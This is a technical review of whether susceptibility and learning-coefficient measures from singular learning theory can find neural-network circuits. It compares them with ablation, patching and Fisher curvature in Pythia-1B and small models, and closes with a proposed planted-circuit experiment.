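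The weights computed for this 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias towards long and heavily formatted answers in versions with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly in a Llama model, without new susceptibility estimates. Reusing the weights saves computation, but the fact that they transfer suggests that they describe the training data at least as much as the internals of one model. Finding circuits requires information specific to each model's internals, because the same circuit can form in different heads in two models trained on the same text, as it did across the four seeds.

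Work on agents is at an earlier stage. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) studies agents that learn by trial and error in a simple grid world. Its theory predicts that they move in stages from simple policies with high regret, meaning they earn much less reward than they could, to more complex policies with low regret. Experiments that measure complexity with the local learning coefficient support this prediction. The coefficient can show when a policy becomes more complex, but without susceptibilities for separate components, it can't show which parts of the network changed.

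Wang and Murfet propose, as future work, using patterning to make unwanted policies harder to learn. Their example is an agent that should look for cheese but learns to go to the corner where the cheese usually is. In principle, researchers could find training situations that raise the complexity of the corner policy and give those situations more weight, as in the bracket experiment. They would first need a model of each policy to measure.

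## Whether weight geometry and interventions agree

In four small transformers, susceptibilities identified induction heads that an earlier study had found. To find unknown circuits this way, researchers would need the agreement to hold generally, so that components that stand out when weights move also matter when someone removes or replaces their outputs. Two tests provide evidence on this, a small one by Baker and colleagues and a much larger one from November 2026.

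### Susceptibilities and ablation, token by token

Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between per-token susceptibilities and ablation effects when they tested one attention head in each layer on GitHub code and mathematics problems. One might have expected a clear negative correlation, since a head that helps predict a token should have a negative susceptibility, and ablating it should raise the token's loss.

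One example supports their view that susceptibilities add new information. In a legal text, another head's positive susceptibilities clearly marked repeated phrases, but neither the ablation effects nor the model's ordinary losses showed that pattern.

Susceptibilities may also describe a property of the loss that has little to do with what a head computes. The check can't rule this out, partly because neither of the two heads belongs to the induction circuit, where the researchers knew what to expect. Ablation is also an imperfect measure, since self-repair can hide a component's role. A better test would compare many components in a model whose circuit researchers had identified without using weight geometry.

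### A bracket circuit found by interventions alone

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, ran such a test on all 154 released training checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a language model with 16 layers. Each layer has eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components.

The task is to close nested brackets, as in ( [ ] ). Wherever a closing bracket comes next, the model has to match the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The standard algorithm keeps a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when the matching closing bracket appears. With four types of bracket, Pythia-1B's top prediction is right 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are predictions of an opening bracket, which would usually also be valid. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the right one first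 86% of the time.

To find the circuit, the researchers ablated each component, then restored components to an ablated model until the right bracket's lead over a wrong one reached 80% of its normal value. They used attention patterns, probes and path patching to assign roles to 26 components (layers count from 0):

| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| encode the current token | the MLP and all eight heads of layer 0 |
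| update the stack | the MLPs of layers 1–5 and three heads |
| read the required bracket type | five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| turn the type into a closing bracket | the MLP of layer 11 |
| shape the final prediction | the MLPs of layers 13–15 |

A probe could read the nesting depth accurately from layer 2 even before training, so probes alone would have been poor evidence. The researchers therefore identified directions in the residual stream for four variables (the token, the stack, the position and the answer) and intervened on them in new strings. Keeping only these directions in the outputs of 24 components preserved 76% of the correct bracket's lead. Removing the stack directions from the eight components that update the stack cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions left it between 58% and 63%. Removing the three answer directions from 15 components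 cut accuracy to 39.3%.

This is strong evidence that the model tracks something like a stack. The evidence for the exact list of 26 heads is weaker, because seven of the heads in the last test aren't on the list and the rest of the model ran normally in all these tests.

### Why a weight change is also a patch

Weight geometry and interventions should agree because other components depend on a head's weights only through the head's output. Suppose researchers change the weights, record the head's new output at every position, restore the original weights and patch in the recorded output. Every later component then receives the same input as it would with the altered head, so the predictions are the same. When Ji and colleagues checked this, the log-probabilities matched exactly for an MLP and to within about 0.00002 for a head.

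A patch chosen for one prompt may not correspond to any weight change, because a single weight change has to produce the new outputs on all inputs at once. Zero ablation does correspond to a weight change, but the resulting weights may be far from the trained ones.

Researchers can also use the equivalence to see which variables a weight change disturbs. In one test on a head in layer 14, they sampled eight weight settings and patched in only the part of each output change along the three answer directions. This changed the predictions 67% as much as the full change did, compared with 3–4% for random subspaces of 94 dimensions. On natural text, the figure was only 5%.

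### Trace, gain and count

The researchers measure a weight change by the KL divergence between the model's original and new predictions. The curvature of this divergence around the trained weights is the Fisher information, and they summarise it for each component in three ways:

- The Fisher trace adds up the curvature over all directions in which the component's weights can move. It is proportional to the average effect of a small random change.
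- The gain Fisher is the curvature in a single direction, the one that scales the component's whole output up or down.
- The count is roughly the number of directions with curvature above a cutoff, however far above it they are.

Weight geometry and interventions can disagree even for a component with two weights. Suppose its output is w₁ + w₂ on every input, and changing the output by Δ gives a divergence of Δ²/2.

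| | Weights 1 and 0.9 | Weights 1 and −0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Fisher trace | 2 | 2 |
| Constrained directions | 1 | 1 |
| Gain Fisher | 3.61 | 0.01 |
| Divergence after zero ablation | 1.805 | 0.005 |

The predictions are equally sensitive to w₁ + w₂ in both cases, so the trace and the count are the same. Only the gain Fisher reflects how much output there is to remove. If later components became twice as sensitive to this output, the trace, the gain Fisher and the ablation effect would all quadruple, but the count would still be 1.

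The local learning coefficient is closely related to two of these measures. If the loss is quadratic with curvatures μ_i, its estimate is

λ = ½ Σ_i tμ_i / (tμ_i + γ)

where t is the posterior's strength and γ is the strength of the pull towards the trained weights. Take two directions with curvatures of 10 and 0.1. When t/γ is 0.001, they contribute about 0.005 and 0.00005, so the estimate is proportional to the trace. When t/γ is 1,000, each contributes about 0.5, so the estimate counts directions. In Pythia-1B, the curvatures had no clear gap between large and small, so the count kept growing as t/γ increased, and its value depends on the settings.

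Fisher information, which measures curvature, could also explain what a learning coefficient seems to detect. If curvature accounts for the whole estimate, researchers can compute the curvature directly, without sampling. Ji and colleagues tested this within a region where predictions stay nearly the same: divergence was at most 0.02 and accuracy changed by at most two percentage points, among other limits. At a setting where the estimate had already begun to count directions, curvature typically accounted for all but about 0.03% of it.

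### Agreement at the end of training

At the final checkpoint, the researchers ranked all 144 components by estimated learning coefficient and by the divergence that zero ablation caused. The rank correlation was 0.64 overall, 0.51 among heads and 0.80 among MLPs. Ranking components by the Fisher trace gave almost the same order as ranking them by the estimate (0.997), so these correlations describe how curvature relates to the effects of ablation.

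On natural text that contains brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among heads it was −0.18. The researchers note that they hadn't identified the circuit on such text, but they measured both quantities again on it, so this doesn't explain the drop. Noise may contribute, since the natural text had only 177 closing brackets to score, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings.

The size of the intervention doesn't explain the drop either. Scaling each output down by 1%, instead of removing it, gave correlations of 0.64 on bracket strings and 0.19 on natural text. The more likely reason is that ablation tests one direction, while the trace adds up all the directions available to a head's roughly two million weights.

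The result also depends on the scale used to compare weight changes. The main analysis scaled each change to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. Using the same absolute scale for every weight raised the correlations to 0.86 and 0.56, although this also altered the overall size of the changes. Baker and colleagues' sampler also uses an absolute scale, so the higher correlations may be more relevant to susceptibilities.

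### Changes during training

A measure that tracks causal effects through training could show when a circuit forms. For each component, Ji and colleagues correlated changes in its geometry between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in its ablation effect, adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. They then replaced the component's ablation effect with the median effect of all components, to see how much of the agreement was a trend shared by the whole model. The table gives median correlations.

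| Measure | Own effect, all 144 | Shared trend | Own effect, 26 in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Count | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The Fisher trace agreed with the trend shared across components about as well as with the component's own effect. Pairing it with the effect of another component chosen at random still gave a correlation of 0.26. Some of the agreement is specific to the component, since for 82% of components the trace matched the component's own effect better than it typically matched the effects of others. But the correlation was almost as high outside the circuit (0.49) as inside it, so it does little to identify which components belong to the circuit.

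One reason for the shared trend is that a component's curvature depends on the rest of the network. The researchers built hybrid models from parts of different checkpoints and found that a component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the changes in its Fisher trace. The rest came from the earlier layers, which determine the component's input, and the remaining parts of the network, which determine how much its output matters.

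The gain Fisher agreed closely with ablation, but the two are nearly the same measurement, because the gain Fisher rescales the output slightly and ablation rescales it to zero. Their agreement shows that small interventions predict large ones here, which is useful but doesn't require sampling weights.

The count is specific to each component, but it fails for components inside the circuit, which matter most for circuit finding. Its correlation was only 0.09 for those components, compared with 0.47 for the 118 outside the circuit. Ji and colleagues argue that this happens because the effect of a circuit component grows along directions that the data already constrain, as in the example where later components become more sensitive.

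### Redundant heads and interacting pairs

The eight heads in layer 0 can largely stand in for one another. At training step 32,000, ablating all of them together lowered the right bracket's lead by 2.80, while their separate effects added up to only 0.08. Over training, changes in the sum of their Fisher traces tracked changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71) but, as the researchers had predicted, not changes in their joint effect (0.03).

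Measuring the eight heads as one component doesn't solve the problem. For a quadratic loss, a group's estimated learning coefficient can't exceed the sum of its members' estimates, but the effect of ablating the group can be far larger than the sum of its members' ablation effects. At the final checkpoint, the estimate for the group was 3.90, and the estimates for the individual heads summed to 4.14.

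In principle, the learning coefficient can detect a redundancy that curvature misses. Ji and colleagues give the example of an output a + b − ab, where the weights a and b are both trained to 1. Setting either weight to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 changes it to 0. If u and v are the changes in the two weights, the output is 1 − uv and the squared error is u²v². This error has no curvature at the trained weights and stays at zero if only one weight changes. It rises when both change, so samples that vary the two weights together can reveal the redundancy. To find redundant groups of components in a real network, researchers would still have to decide which components to vary together.

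Measurements on pairs of components showed a weak but repeatable correlation. The researchers measured how much changing one component's output altered the model's response to another, beyond what either could produce alone. They compared this with the part of the joint ablation effect that remained after allowing for the separate effects and for any interaction that arises without such a change in response. For 43 pairs within the circuit, the median correlation over training was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three independent sets of strings, compared with about 0.05 for matched control pairs.

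The circuit pairs' median stayed at or above 0.10 when any one component was left out, so the signal doesn't come from a single component. But 28 of the 43 pairs were between layer-0 heads, and the researchers measured interactions by rescaling outputs instead of sampling weights. The correlation is also too weak to show whether a particular pair is connected.

### Samples that leave the region

Learning coefficients and susceptibilities describe a trained model only if the sampled weights still behave like that model. Ji and colleagues ran SGLD, the usual sampler, with standard settings on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints. After 160 steps, the weights had moved by about three times their typical size, and by about seven times with a larger step size. None of the 48 chains at either step size ended in the region where predictions are preserved.

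The noise explains most of this. When the other forces are weak, noise of variance ε per step spreads each weight by about √(εS) after S steps. With ε = 0.00001 and S = 160, that is 0.04, about three times the size of a typical weight in these components. The gradient steps also trained the model further on the sampled batch, so the average loss usually fell below its starting value. This made the estimated learning coefficient negative in at least 21 of 24 cases, although the true coefficient can't be negative.

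A much stronger pull towards the trained weights would leave almost no information about the data in the samples. Without the loss, the spread settles at 1/√γ, where γ is the strength of the pull. This is 0.1 for the standard γ of 100. Limiting the spread to about 5% of the weights' typical size would take a γ of around 700,000, and the pull would then overwhelm the loss gradient. Ji and colleagues therefore drew random weight changes directly, discarded those outside the region and reweighted the rest by their loss.

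A ranking can be reproducible even when the samples have left the region. In a separate set of SGLD runs that typically moved the weights by nearly five times their size, the components' rankings on bracket strings and natural text had a median correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.35 for ablation effects.

Better samplers may help with part of the problem. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests samplers on deep linear networks, where the true learning coefficient is known from theory. Two versions of SGLD that adapt the step size to each weight were more accurate and more consistent than the others, but above a certain step size, one of them gave estimates orders of magnitude higher than the theoretical maximum. Ji and colleagues used plain SGLD, but with a γ of 100, weights in flat directions could move far from their trained values even with a perfect sampler.

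### What carries over to susceptibilities

Ji and colleagues measured learning coefficients and curvature, not susceptibilities, so their correlations with ablation don't carry over. A short calculation shows the difference. Let H be the curvature matrix of the ordinary loss for one component, and let D be the change in that matrix when the data shift. If both losses are quadratic and the pull towards the trained weights dominates, then

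λ ≈ t tr(H) / (2γ)

χ ≈ −tr(HD) / (2γ²)

where tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. If H has curvature only in one direction and D only in another, perpendicular to it, the susceptibility is zero however large the Fisher trace is. A component can therefore matter greatly to the model and not respond at all to a particular shift.

A component also has no single susceptibility to compare with its ablation effect. *Towards Spectroscopy* notes that per-token susceptibilities average to zero over the training distribution, so a comparison would have to use a particular shift in that distribution, for example towards bracket strings. The matches between susceptibility clusters and autoencoder features don't provide this comparison, because they compare susceptibilities with activations, not the effects of interventions.

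The equivalence between weight changes and patches carries over, since it holds for every sampled setting of a component's weights. The sampling problem also carries over, because if models with the sampled weights make very different predictions from the trained model, the covariance describes them instead of the trained model.

The severity of this problem depends on the model and the settings. Baker and colleagues used a γ of 300, which allows a spread of about 0.06 in flat directions. Their method still separated the right heads in all four small transformers, so the samples must have kept some useful information in those models. This doesn't show that the same settings would work in Pythia-1B.

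Fisher information is a rival explanation here too. The formula for χ uses only two curvature matrices, and researchers could estimate it without SGLD. Computing this curvature part on the same samples, as Ji and colleagues did for the learning coefficient, would show how much the cubic terms that Elliott and Murfet emphasise add to it.

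## What a general susceptibility-based method would need

A general circuit finder would take a trained network and ordinary text, and return behaviours, components and connections that nobody had identified beforehand. Susceptibilities have not done this yet, because researchers already knew about the induction heads that the method separated. The requirements below are a proposal, not an agreed standard, and each addresses a shortcoming of existing methods.

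### Units and cost

Susceptibility studies usually use attention heads as predefined units. If one head continues repeated phrases in prose and closes brackets in code, its column in the response matrix mixes the two jobs, and no analysis of the columns can show which of the head's weights do which job. A general method would have to find its own units. Elliott and Murfet allow any block of weights to be a component, so single neurons would qualify, as would the subcomponents that parameter decomposition produces.

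If Cammarata is right that neurons are already readable, the method doesn't need to search for units. But it would then take much more computation, since every neuron would need its own sampling run.

All the components could share one run in which every weight moves, as ordinary losses already can, but this alternative to separate runs is untested. For each weight setting in that run, researchers could copy one component's weights into the trained network and measure the rise in loss. The covariance formula applies to this rise because it is an ordinary observable.

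Noise limits what sharing a run between components can save. Suppose that 400 components contribute equally and independently to the fluctuations in a token's loss. Even an observable that tracks one component's contribution perfectly has a correlation of only 1/√400 = 0.05 with that loss. Measuring this to within about 0.01 takes 10,000 independent samples, so covering all 400 components would take 4 million forward passes. Separate runs of 100 samples each would need only 40,000 samples in total. Sharing a run would save nothing unless researchers could estimate each rise in loss with less computation. They could use curvature for this, but that would discard the higher-order terms that are supposed to justify sampling.

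### Behaviours that nobody specified

Patching and edge attribution patching (EAP) can't find a mechanism that nobody thought to look for. Susceptibilities are most useful here, since the 510 clusters in Pythia-14M came from ordinary text with no behaviour chosen in advance.

Other methods can also get from unlabelled text to circuits. *Towards Spectroscopy* discusses earlier work by Michaud and colleagues that groups tokens by the gradients of their losses, and notes that Marks and colleagues used this technique to choose behaviours for their sparse feature circuits. Michaud and colleagues reported that most of their clusters involve predicting one particular token. Many susceptibility clusters instead group different tokens with the same role. A fair test would be to give both sets of clusters to the same circuit finder and check whether the broader susceptibility clusters lead to circuits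 that the gradient clusters miss.

Larger models also have fewer susceptibility clusters. *Towards Spectroscopy* suggests learning a feature dictionary from the susceptibilities, which would let one token belong to several patterns.

### Wiring

A circuit includes the connections between components, but two components can respond to data in the same way whether or not one feeds into the other. As a toy example original to this report, suppose three networks have each learned to output their input x. In each network, component A has one weight, a, and component B has one weight, b.

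- **Series:** A outputs ax, and B multiplies this by b. Both weights are 1.
- **Parallel:** A outputs ax, B outputs bx, and the network adds them. Both weights are 1/2.
- **Gated:** A outputs ax, B outputs b whatever the input is, and a later step multiplies the two. Both weights are 1.

Let u be a change in a, and v a change in b.

| | Series | Parallel | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does A feed B? | yes | no | no |
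| Output when only a changes | (1 + u)x | (1 + u)x | (1 + u)x |
| Output when only b changes | (1 + v)x | (1 + v)x | (1 + v)x |
| Output when both change | (1 + u)(1 + v)x | (1 + u + v)x | (1 + u)(1 + v)x |
| Output with A ablated to zero | 0 | x/2 | 0 |
| Output when only B receives A's change | (1 + u)x | x | x |

With the loss ½(output − x)², changing a alone raises the loss by u²x²/2 in every network and on every input, so the sampling runs for single components give identical results. The run that moves all the weights can differ, but in this example it only multiplies each column by a constant. Every column is proportional to x² minus its average, so all six columns are the same after standardisation, provided the sampled weights stay close to the trained ones.

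Measuring pairs of components helps with part of the problem. When x = 1 and u = v = 0.1, each change alone raises the loss by 0.005, while both together raise it by 0.02205 in series and 0.02 in parallel. The parallel pair also seems to interact strongly, because squaring the combined error produces a cross term even when the outputs only add. Subtracting the increase a purely additive network would give leaves 0.00205 for the series pair and zero for the parallel pair.

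Ji and colleagues use a measure of this kind, the mixed quartic coefficient, which compares the model with a reference whose logits respond linearly to both changes. In Pythia-1B, its median correlation with joint-ablation effects was only 0.16 to 0.19 for pairs in the circuit. Their other pairwise measure, interaction curvature, counts only the joint response that neither component could produce alone. It would miss the series pair here because the extra output uvx has the same form as ux, the output change A can produce alone.

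No such measure can distinguish the series network from the gated one. Their outputs depend on the two weights in the same way, so their losses agree for every setting of the weights. This matters for real models because transformers contain many multiplications, such as the one between queries and keys in attention.

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) shows that two algorithms computing the same function can have different loss geometry. The series and parallel networks are a simple example. The gated network shows that different wiring can also produce the same geometry.

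Telling all three networks apart requires a path-restricted observable, which measures the rise in loss when B receives A's altered output and every other component receives A's normal output. It equals u²x²/2 in the series network and zero in the others. To measure it, researchers would sample A's weights, record its new output and patch that output into B's input alone. This is path patching with sampled weights in place of a contrasting prompt, so it keeps the main advantage of susceptibilities, but the information about wiring comes from the patch. It also takes a lot of compute, since 100 samples for each of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges would mean 3.2 million patched runs per batch of text.

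### What a response matrix can show about structure

Wiring is harder to recover in a neural network than Elliott and Murfet's lattice analogy suggests. In their three-region lattice, the upper of two probes in region A had a covariance of about 15 with B and 3 with C, and the lower had 4 and 13, so the covariance table showed roughly where each probe was. This worked because the probes were themselves parts of the lattice. In a neural network, the table's rows are pieces of text, so no entry directly compares one component with another.

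Even so, a response matrix can reveal how a computation is organised. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) studied machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between five internal states, and then accept or reject the string. The task was to accept strings of As and Bs that contain an A, and strings of 0s and 1s that contain a 0. Each component was one entry in the machine's instruction table, such as "on reading B in state 1, go to state 2". To make the loss smooth, the researchers gave each entry a small probability of being misread.

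Some of these machines are path-separated, meaning that inputs they accept and inputs they reject pass through different intermediate states. Snikkers and colleagues proved that in the response matrix of a path-separated machine, the block that pairs accepted inputs with the instructions for reject-side states has a rank of at most two, so all its rows are combinations of two patterns. The same is true of the block that pairs rejected inputs with the instructions for accept-side states. In their experiments the converse also held, so a machine was path-separated exactly when some division of its states gave two such blocks.

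They also proved that a machine's symmetries carry over to its response matrix. If swapping A with 0, B with 1, and perhaps some of the states with each other leaves a machine unchanged, the matching swap of rows and columns leaves its response matrix unchanged.

These results are the best evidence so far that susceptibilities reflect an algorithm's internal organisation, because the researchers knew in advance each machine's exact algorithm, its components and which inputs it should accept. Path separation is a property of many instructions together, so the results are compatible with the failure to identify a single connection in the three small networks.

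### Redundancy, baselines and predictions

A backup component can make another component's column meaningless. If component B fully compensates for any change in component A, the loss never rises during A's sampling run, and A's true column is zero. Standardising the column then divides sampling noise by its own small spread, which makes the noise look like a normal response. Sampling pairs of components together would reveal the problem, but Pythia-1.4B has 73,536 pairs of heads. Sampling one head in that model costs about $13, so sampling every pair at the same price per run would cost nearly $1 million. No other circuit finder fully solves this problem, so it may be unfair to demand a full solution, but a method could at least report which columns are too small to trust.

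Sampling also has to improve on curvature, which explained almost all of the learning-coefficient estimates in Pythia-1B as long as the sampled weights preserved the model's predictions. Snikkers and colleagues give a small theoretical example in which susceptibilities detect structure that the matrix of second derivatives misses, so improvement is possible in principle. The comparison matters even for someone who only wants to find circuits, because it determines whether sampling is worth the computation it requires.

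The method must also be able to return an empty result. Principal component analysis returns a second component even from a table of random numbers, so the existence of PC2 isn't evidence of a circuit. The method should accept a circuit only if it passes the comparison with randomised networks that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. Requiring an empty result from every untrained network would be too strict, because the text has patterns of its own and random weights may still respond differently to spaces and words.

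Finally, the method should predict the effects of interventions that weren't used to find the circuit. Because a susceptibility is a derivative, it needn't predict the effect of removing a head completely. But a circuit claim should still predict the effects of small interventions, such as scaling a head's output down by 5%.

### How existing methods compare

The ratings below are a judgement based on the published evidence. "Gradient scores" means EAP and its variants.

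| Requirement | Patching | Gradient scores | Attribution graphs | Susceptibilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds its own units | No | No | Partly. It learns features, but many change when training is repeated. | No |
| Avoids a run for every unit | No | Yes | Yes, after training the transcoder | No |
| Needs no chosen behaviour | No | No | Partly. Someone still chooses the prompt. | Yes |
| Recovers wiring | Yes, with path patching | Yes, approximately | Partly. Frozen attention hides why a head attends where it does. | No |
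| Handles redundancy | Partly. Someone must know what to remove together. | No | Partly. It shows parallel contributions but not inactive backups. | No |
| Beats a cheaper baseline | Not always. EAP-IG sometimes finds better circuits. | Yes | Unclear. Corrected neurons can match predictions better than transcoders. | Unclear. Curvature may do as well. |
| Finds little in null cases | Partly. Its circuits fit trained networks better than control networks. | Partly, for the same reason | Unclear | Unclear. Random noise around the weights still produced 288 clusters. |
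| Predicts new interventions | Partly. Circuits often fail on new kinds of prompt. | Partly, for the same reason | Partly. It predicts directions better than sizes. | Partly. It predicts some effects of changing the training data. |

No method in the table meets every requirement. Susceptibilities can suggest behaviours to investigate but can't trace connections, while path patching can trace connections once someone has chosen a behaviour. Combining them looks more promising than trying to infer connections from the response matrix alone.

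### Whether the result has to be a subgraph

Some of the researchers who developed susceptibilities don't present them mainly as a way to find subgraphs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes the approach as different in some respects from the prevailing "circuit-centric" one. It reports that the four training runs of the small transformer produced models with strikingly similar overall structure, even though the models used different heads for induction.

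Susceptibilities can also be useful when we don't know how a model's components are connected. *Patterning* sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit by reweighting the training data, and its calculation used no information about which head feeds which. It also limited the growth of a group of spacing tokens that stood out in the model's susceptibilities, and promoted the growth of a similar group for delimiters. Susceptibilities may therefore be enough for a developer who wants to encourage or prevent a behaviour during training.

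This fits a wider change of priorities. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering, partly because progress had been disappointing. The team now prefers problems with a measurable proxy task, so it can tell whether a technique works. By that standard, a data change that reliably prevents an unwanted behaviour is a success even if nobody can identify the circuit responsible.

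This is a good reason not to require wiring from every use of susceptibilities. But someone who wants to monitor or edit a mechanism in a trained model still needs to know which parts to watch or change. The pragmatic standard is also hard to meet. The same post says that most interpretability techniques work poorly on large models, agents and long chains of thought, and *Towards Spectroscopy* acknowledges that nobody has yet demonstrated susceptibility analysis at frontier scale.

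### Whether circuits are well defined

A deeper objection is that researchers don't know what they are looking for. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026), a LessWrong essay of 15 November, starts from "circuit Darwinism", the idea that circuits compete during training and gradient descent selects among them. Its author had thought that the remaining task was to formalise where one circuit ends and another begins. The essay treats that question as the main problem, and argues that the field needs a clearer account of what computation in a neural network consists of.

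Part of the confusion is that "circuit" has several meanings. The forum question *What is a circuit?* contrasts a subgraph with a sequence of operations on features. The series and gated networks are different subgraphs, because A feeds B in only one of them, but they arguably perform the same operations, because both multiply the input by a and by b. A method that can't distinguish the two networks fails if a circuit is a subgraph, but may be adequate if a circuit is a sequence of operations.

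The search for circuits can still be useful despite this objection, because a researcher can choose a definition, state which interventions would count against a proposed circuit, and so make a claim that others can test. The essay also sketches a definition based on the intuition that the parts of a circuit "live together, die together", which looks for parts that training selects together. Susceptibilities seem well suited to this, since they show which components respond together when the data changes. They would still group the two parallel components, which respond together without being connected, so a definition based on shared selection would probably pick out different circuits from one based on how components are connected.

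The essay's criticism is strongest where the definition of a circuit changes with the method. If a group of similar columns counts as a circuit just because the method found it, no result could show that the method had failed.

### A decisive experiment

Researchers could settle much of this with small models. The design below is a proposal, and its thresholds are judgement calls.

One team would train 80 four-layer transformers on ordinary text and plant a known circuit in each. Twenty would have two key heads in series, 20 would have them in parallel, 20 would have them in a gated arrangement, and 20 would have a main head and a backup that takes over when it fails. The team would place the heads at random and, where possible, match the arrangements so that small changes to a single head have similar effects. After training, it would use path patching to confirm that each model still relies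 on the planted connections. It would also prepare 40 null models, 20 trained on text without the planted behaviour and 20 with random weights.

A second team would receive the weights and the text, but no list of behaviours, and would test two methods:

- standard susceptibilities, with heads as components;
- susceptibilities with joint sampling and path-restricted observables.

It would compare them with a curvature-only version computed on the same samples, random noise around the weights, random groups of heads, and gradient clusters followed by EAP-IG. A separate run of EAP-IG with the right contrast prompts would show what is possible when someone already knows the behaviour. Before the first team carried out any interventions, the second team would rank 50 interventions per model by how much it expected each one to change the predictions on new text.

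To pass, a method would have to meet all of these conditions:

- In each arrangement, it finds at least 80% of the planted components, and at least 80% of the components it reports for the behaviour are planted ones.
- It names the right arrangement in at least 64 of the 80 models. Guessing would get about 20.
- It reports a circuit for the planted behaviour in at most 2 of the 40 null models. A method with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would manage this less than 1% of the time.
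- Its ranking of the interventions has a correlation of at least 0.7 with their measured effects, close to what attribution graphs achieved for effects on later features.
- It finds components and predicts interventions better than the curvature-only version, by a margin that is unlikely to be chance.

The three small networks above suggest that standard susceptibilities will fail to identify the arrangement. Susceptibilities would still be useful for deciding where to patch if they found the right components. If curvature did equally well, researchers could stop sampling for this purpose. The path-restricted version would also have to beat gradient clusters followed by EAP-IG, because that combination starts from unlabelled text too and needs much less compute.

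Planted circuits may be unusually tidy, so a method that finds them should next be tested on models that nobody designed to contain a particular circuit. The models in *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* would be a reasonable next step, since each neuron has only a few connections for researchers to check. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) provides a harder test. It is a collection of tiny networks trained on algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that Hilton and his collaborators believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 parameters and did not succeed, so a new method's explanation of that network could only be judged by its predictions.
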